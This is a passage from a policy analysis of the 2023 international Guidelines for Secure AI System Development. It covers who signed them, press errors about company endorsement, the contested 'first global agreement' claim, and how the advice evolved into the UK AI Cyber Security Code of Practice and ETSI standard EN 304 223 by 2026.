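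Kühn's *Internationale Kooperationen bei KI zur Bewältigung gemeinsamer Aufgaben*, a set of slides from Germany's BSI about its work with foreign partners on AI, lists the guidelines first in a series of papers that runs to 2025.

The available account of Nigeria's participation is a press article, *Nigeria and 17 Other Countries Sign Guidelines for Secure AI System Development* (Njoya, 2023). It reported that companies "must" build security into their AI systems under the agreement, but the guidelines impose no such duty anywhere. No statement from NITDA has been found, so its reasons for signing and any contribution it made remain unknown.

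None of these agencies identified a passage it had written or changed. All except the NSA said they had joined, endorsed or signed a text that others had led. That fits the usual practice of co-sealing, but agencies would probably leave their comments on drafts out of a short public notice even if they had made many.

### The companies that did not sign

Every signatory on the NCSC's list is a public body, but several publications wrongly reported that technology companies had also signed the guidelines. The guidelines list the partner agencies and the outside contributors on the same page, under separate headings.

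The error is clearest in Computer Weekly, whose article opened by saying that "tech companies and governments" had jointly countersigned the document. It also quoted Paul Brucciani of WithSecure, who called Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI "signatories" and praised the NCSC and CISA for assembling the list so quickly. ISMS.online, which sells compliance software, repeated in 2024 that the four companies had endorsed the guidelines. SiliconANGLE made a slightly different mistake by including "AI vendors" among the bodies that had jointly released them.

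Silicon Republic correctly reported that government organisations had published the guidelines and that companies, including Google, IBM and Amazon, had contributed.

The British government's publicity made it easier to assume, mistakenly, that the companies involved had signed the guidelines. The NCSC advertised them as "written in partnership with industry", and Donelan spoke of "uniting nations and companies". Both phrases are defensible as descriptions of the drafting, but a journalist in a hurry could easily misread them.

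The difference between endorsement and acknowledgement matters to these companies' AI customers. If OpenAI had endorsed the guidelines, a business using its models could have asked why a product fell short of advice that OpenAI publicly supported. An acknowledgement doesn't support that argument, because a company can comment on a draft and still disagree with the final version.

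## The claim to be the first global agreement, and what followed to December 2026

### Who made the claim

Several officials called the guidelines a first, in slightly different terms. The NCSC described them as "the first of their kind to be agreed globally". In the same release, US homeland security secretary Alejandro Mayorkas called them "an historic agreement that developers must invest in", protecting customers throughout a system's design and development.

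In *US, Britain, other countries ink agreement to make AI 'secure by design'*, Satter and Bartz paraphrased an unnamed senior US official as calling the document the first detailed international agreement on keeping AI safe from rogue actors. Jen Easterly told them it was "the first time that we have seen an affirmation" that AI should be about more than cool features, speed to market and low costs.

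Mayorkas's sentence looks like a garbled version of a line in the guidelines. The agencies wrote that following secure-by-design principles takes significant resources, and that developers "must invest" in features that protect customers. They used "must" to describe what it takes to follow the principles, but in Mayorkas's version it sounds like a duty that 18 countries had agreed to impose.

### "First"

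The NCSC's claim depends heavily on the words "of their kind", because governments had made agreements about AI before. In 2019 the G20, whose members include China, India and Brazil, adopted a set of AI principles, one of which covers robustness, security and safety. The UK government's *A call for views on the cyber security of AI* says the UK reaffirmed its commitment to them in September 2023. The Bletchley Declaration came less than four weeks before the guidelines, and Michelle Donelan called it "the first international agreement on safe and responsible AI" in the NCSC's release.

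The guidelines do differ from these earlier texts. The Bletchley Declaration contains no instructions for securing a system. The G7's Hiroshima code is meant only for developers of the most advanced AI, and security is one of its eleven subjects. The October "Secure by Design" paper has only one paragraph on AI.

But that paragraph weakens Easterly's version of the claim. Her own agency and 17 other bodies had affirmed that AI makers should take responsibility for their customers' security, six weeks before she called such an affirmation the first.

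The unnamed official's version is the most defensible because it includes the word "detailed". The NCSC and Germany's BSI had each published detailed advice on AI security, and ENISA, the EU's cyber security agency, had published a framework for it. But there is no known earlier text in which agencies from many countries jointly gave developers detailed advice specifically on AI security.

### "Global"

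Twenty-eight countries and the EU endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, while agencies from 18 countries backed the guidelines. Thirteen countries are on both lists: Australia, Canada, Chile, France, Germany, Israel, Italy, Japan, Nigeria, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. The Czech Republic, Estonia, New Zealand, Norway and Poland are only on the guidelines list.

The other fifteen Bletchley countries had no signatories to the guidelines: Brazil, China, India, Indonesia, Ireland, Kenya, the Netherlands, the Philippines, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia, Spain, Switzerland, Turkey, Ukraine and the United Arab Emirates. The EU did not sign either, although six of its member states had signatories and the guidelines list ENISA's framework as further reading.

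It is hard to call the guidelines global without China and India, which together have more than a third of the world's population, especially as China is the main rival of the US in AI. The agencies have not disclosed whom they invited, so it is unclear whether any of the fifteen refused. The NCSC probably never asked China, because several signatories are intelligence agencies that spend much of their time dealing with Chinese hacking. The absence of the Netherlands is more surprising, because it had co-sealed both editions of the "Secure by Design" paper and endorsed the Bletchley Declaration. It may simply have missed the deadline.

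Still, the group was unusually broad for detailed security guidance, and "international" would have been an accurate description. The first "Secure by Design" paper had signatories from seven countries, all rich and Western. The guidelines had signatories from every inhabited continent, including Nigeria, Africa's most populous country.

### "Agreement"

The agencies agreed on a text, but no country took on an obligation, and the guidelines include no inspections, reporting or penalties. They end with a disclaimer that the authoring organisations provide the information "as is" and accept no liability for damage from its use, except where the law requires it. Satter and Bartz described the document as one of a series of government initiatives on AI, "few of which carry teeth".

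The NCSC could not have offered much more. In its presentation slides, *Cyber Security of AI Code of Practice and Technical Standard*, the NCSC describes itself as neither a policy department nor a regulator. Many of its partners are in a similar position, and a binding agreement would have needed ministers, negotiators and probably parliaments.

One argument for voluntary guidance is speed. The agencies published 25 days after the Bletchley summit closed, even if they had started drafting well before it. Agencies can also join more easily when they commit to little, which may help explain the presence of Chile and Nigeria. A standards body can later turn voluntary advice into a standard that companies can write into contracts and auditors can check. The drawback is that developers can ignore the advice in the meantime without consequences.

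### From advice to stated requirements

The guidelines fed into standards, mainly through the UK government. On 15 May 2024 DSIT opened a 12-week call for views on a draft Code of Practice. It had based the draft on the guidelines and copied some passages directly. DSIT planned to publish a voluntary Code and then use it as the basis for a global technical standard.

DSIT received 123 responses, five of them from governments according to the NCSC slides. The UK government's *Government response to the Call for Views* (2025) reports that 80% of the 116 respondents who answered the main question supported the plan and 11% opposed it. Some respondents wanted mandatory requirements, either immediately or later. The government kept the Code voluntary, citing the support for its own approach. Other respondents asked for more detail on how to comply, much as early critics of the guidelines had,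 and DSIT commissioned an implementation guide.

The government published the final Code on 31 January 2025. It has 13 principles, including a new one on disposing of data and models at the end of a system's life. DSIT used the vocabulary of standards bodies, in which "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. Three pieces of advice show the change:

| Subject | Guidelines, November 2023 | Draft Code, May 2024 | Final Code, January 2025 |
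|---|---|---|---|
| Checking an outside provider's security | An example of what "you consider" when designing a system | "Shall" | "Shall", and "should" ensure that the provider follows the Code |
| Sharing hashes, so that recipients can verify model files | A description of good practice | "Should" include them in documentation | "Shall" release them for components made available to others |
| Testing security before release | A description of good practice | "Shall" | "Shall" |

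For the furniture shop with the rented chatbot, checking the AI company's security was one of several things to consider under the guidelines. A shop that skips this check cannot truthfully claim to comply with the Code, but it can still decide not to follow it at all, because "shall" is a requirement only for organisations that choose to adopt the Code.

DSIT also divided the responsibilities that the guidelines had mostly given to the "provider". The Code assigns most of its principles to developers, "system operators" that deploy AI, or "data custodians" that control the data. One organisation can have several of these roles.

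Some advice later became weaker or disappeared. The guidelines call for audit logs at no extra charge and for a fallback if a supplier of an essential system falls short, but the standard developed from the Code includes neither. The draft Code called for organisations to review their security training at least every six months, while the final version says "regularly". DSIT wanted readers to treat the Code as an addendum to its separate code for software, so it may have expected that code to cover the more general points.

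### The ETSI standards

DSIT and the NCSC took the Code to ETSI, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute, which has more than 900 member organisations worldwide. The government chose ETSI because industry has a key role there, its standards are free, and its process is usually fast. ETSI (2025) announced a technical specification, TS 104 223, on 23 April 2025, less than three months after the Code came out.

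ETSI then submitted the text to the national standards bodies of more than 30 European countries. It adopted the text as a full European Standard, EN 304 223, on 8 December 2025, two years and eleven days after the NCSC published the guidelines. ETSI (2026) announced the standard on 14 January 2026.

ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) cites the guidelines under seven of its 13 principles and keeps the Code's "shall" for all three subjects in the table. ETSI's *A world first* (2026) credits the NCSC and DSIT with the two documents its committee built on. The guidelines were one of many sources for the standard, which also drew on work by NIST, Google and the BSI.

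National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse the standard and withdraw any conflicting national standards. In Estonia, one of the 18 countries, the national edition, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), has been valid since 31 December 2025.

A European Standard is still voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. ETSI hopes this one will support the cyber security provisions of the EU AI Act, and has mapped the standard's requirements to the Act. However, a different committee, run by the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, is responsible for the standards that will underpin the Act, and the Estonian catalogue entry for EN 304 223 lists no related directive or regulation. Following the standard may therefore not be enough to comply with the Act.

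In January 2026, the trade association techUK reported in *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* that ETSI was still developing its method for assessing whether a system conforms to its new AI security standard, and that the UK Code would "soon" change to match the standard. The government had promised that update when it published the Code. In May 2026, the government's page for the Code, *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* (2025), still listed no change since January 2025.

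Each new document brought another claim to be first. The UK government's *World-leading AI cyber security standard to protect digital economy* promised British businesses a "world-first cyber security standard", meaning the Code. The chair of ETSI's AI security committee called the April 2025 specification "a global first", and ETSI later described the European Standard as the first global standard of its type. By then readers could learn little from the word "first", although the claims can all be true if each refers to a different kind of document.

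### Whether organisations follow the advice

No known survey has asked companies whether they follow the guidelines. The closest figures cover AI security measures in general and are low.

For the call for views, the research company IFF surveyed 350 UK businesses that had adopted AI or were considering it. Of these, 47% had no cyber security practices specifically for AI, and another 13% were unsure whether they did. When asked whether they expected AI companies to build particular security features into their products, 39% said no and 33% didn't know. This lack of demand is a problem for voluntary guidance, which works best when customers ask for what it recommends.

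The UK government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026) has newer data, collected between August and December 2025. According to a summary for businesses in Northern Ireland, *Cyber Security Breaches Survey 2025/26*, 31% of UK businesses were using, adopting or considering AI, and only 24% of those had measures to manage the cyber security risks.

The two surveys used different samples and questions, so they are not evidence of a decline. Both asked businesses about the AI they use themselves, whereas the guidelines are aimed mainly at organisations that provide AI to others. Large AI developers may do much better, but these surveys cannot show whether they do.

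### Later joint guidance

Signatories continued to publish on AI security together, often in smaller groups. In April 2024 the NSA led a paper on deploying AI systems securely, aimed at organisations that run models built by others. Its partners were CISA, the FBI and the national cyber centres of the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. All seven bodies had signed the guidelines, and all are from countries in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. In May 2025 the same three American agencies and the British, Australian and New Zealand centres published a paper on protecting the data used to train and run AI.

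France's ANSSI led a different paper in 2025, on assessing the risks of AI systems and their supply chains. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on building trust in artificial intelligence* records that Canada joined it and mentions no other partners, though there may have been some. The French-led paper recommends prohibiting the use of AI to automate critical actions, which is stricter than the 2023 guidelines' call for "appropriate restrictions" on what an AI component can do.

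In June 2026 the heads of the Five Eyes cyber security agencies warned in a joint call to action that frontier AI can find and exploit vulnerabilities at unprecedented speed and scale. They urged organisations to assess their readiness, get basic security controls right and give their security chiefs enough authority and resources. NCSC NZ's *Leaders of Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Call to Action* names only New Zealand's representative, Catriona Robinson, so it does not show which agency acted for the United States.

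The guidelines had dealt with attacks on AI systems, whereas this warning was about attackers who use AI.

### The promised review

No revised edition of the guidelines is known, although Claire W had promised regular reviews. In April 2026, the Australian copy still listed 27 November 2023 as its last update, and ETSI cited the 2023 text when it adopted its standard two years later. The agencies may have reviewed the guidelines privately and decided to leave them unchanged, but they have not announced this. By comparison, CISA and its partners revised the "Secure by Design" paper after about six months.

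Britain seems to have put its effort into the Code and the ETSI standard instead. That is a reasonable use of limited staff, and the standard now covers the disposal of models and data, which the guidelines barely mention. But a developer who finds the guidelines on an agency's website gets advice from 2023 that only briefly discusses AI that takes actions on its own.

### CISA's position in 2026

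A joint revision would also need CISA, which had lost much of its capacity by 2026. *Dems seek top-to-bottom assessment of CISA workforce* (Starks, 2026) reports that around 1,000 workers had left amid budget cuts under the Trump administration. House Democrats responded with a bill that would require the agency to assess whether it still had the workforce it needed. *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that in October the agency issued a strategy with a yearlong schedule for reviewing its services as it rebuilt.

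As part of the White House's AI security work, President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" on 4 October to coordinate the government's dealings with AI firms, critical infrastructure organisations and civil society. This role overlaps heavily with CISA's normal job, yet the agency was "nowhere to be seen" in the project (Geller, 2026, *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*). Four weeks later, experts warned that the force could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without CISA (Geller, 2026, *As the White House touts its AI task force*). The agency may have been contributing out of public view, though.

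*The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) describes an outside report that called on the government to designate AI as critical infrastructure and make CISA the lead agency for protecting models and data centres.

Trump's nominee to run CISA was Michael LoSapio, an executive at Palantir, one of the companies thanked in the guidelines. At a confirmation hearing in November, he avoided questions about the agency's budget, staffing and priorities (Geller, 2026, *Trump's CISA director pick ducks questions about budget, staffing, priorities*). On 24 November, *Trump's cyber leadership shake-up comes at a critical moment* (Sabin, 2026) described a "leadership vacuum" in US cyber security just as AI-powered threats were growing.
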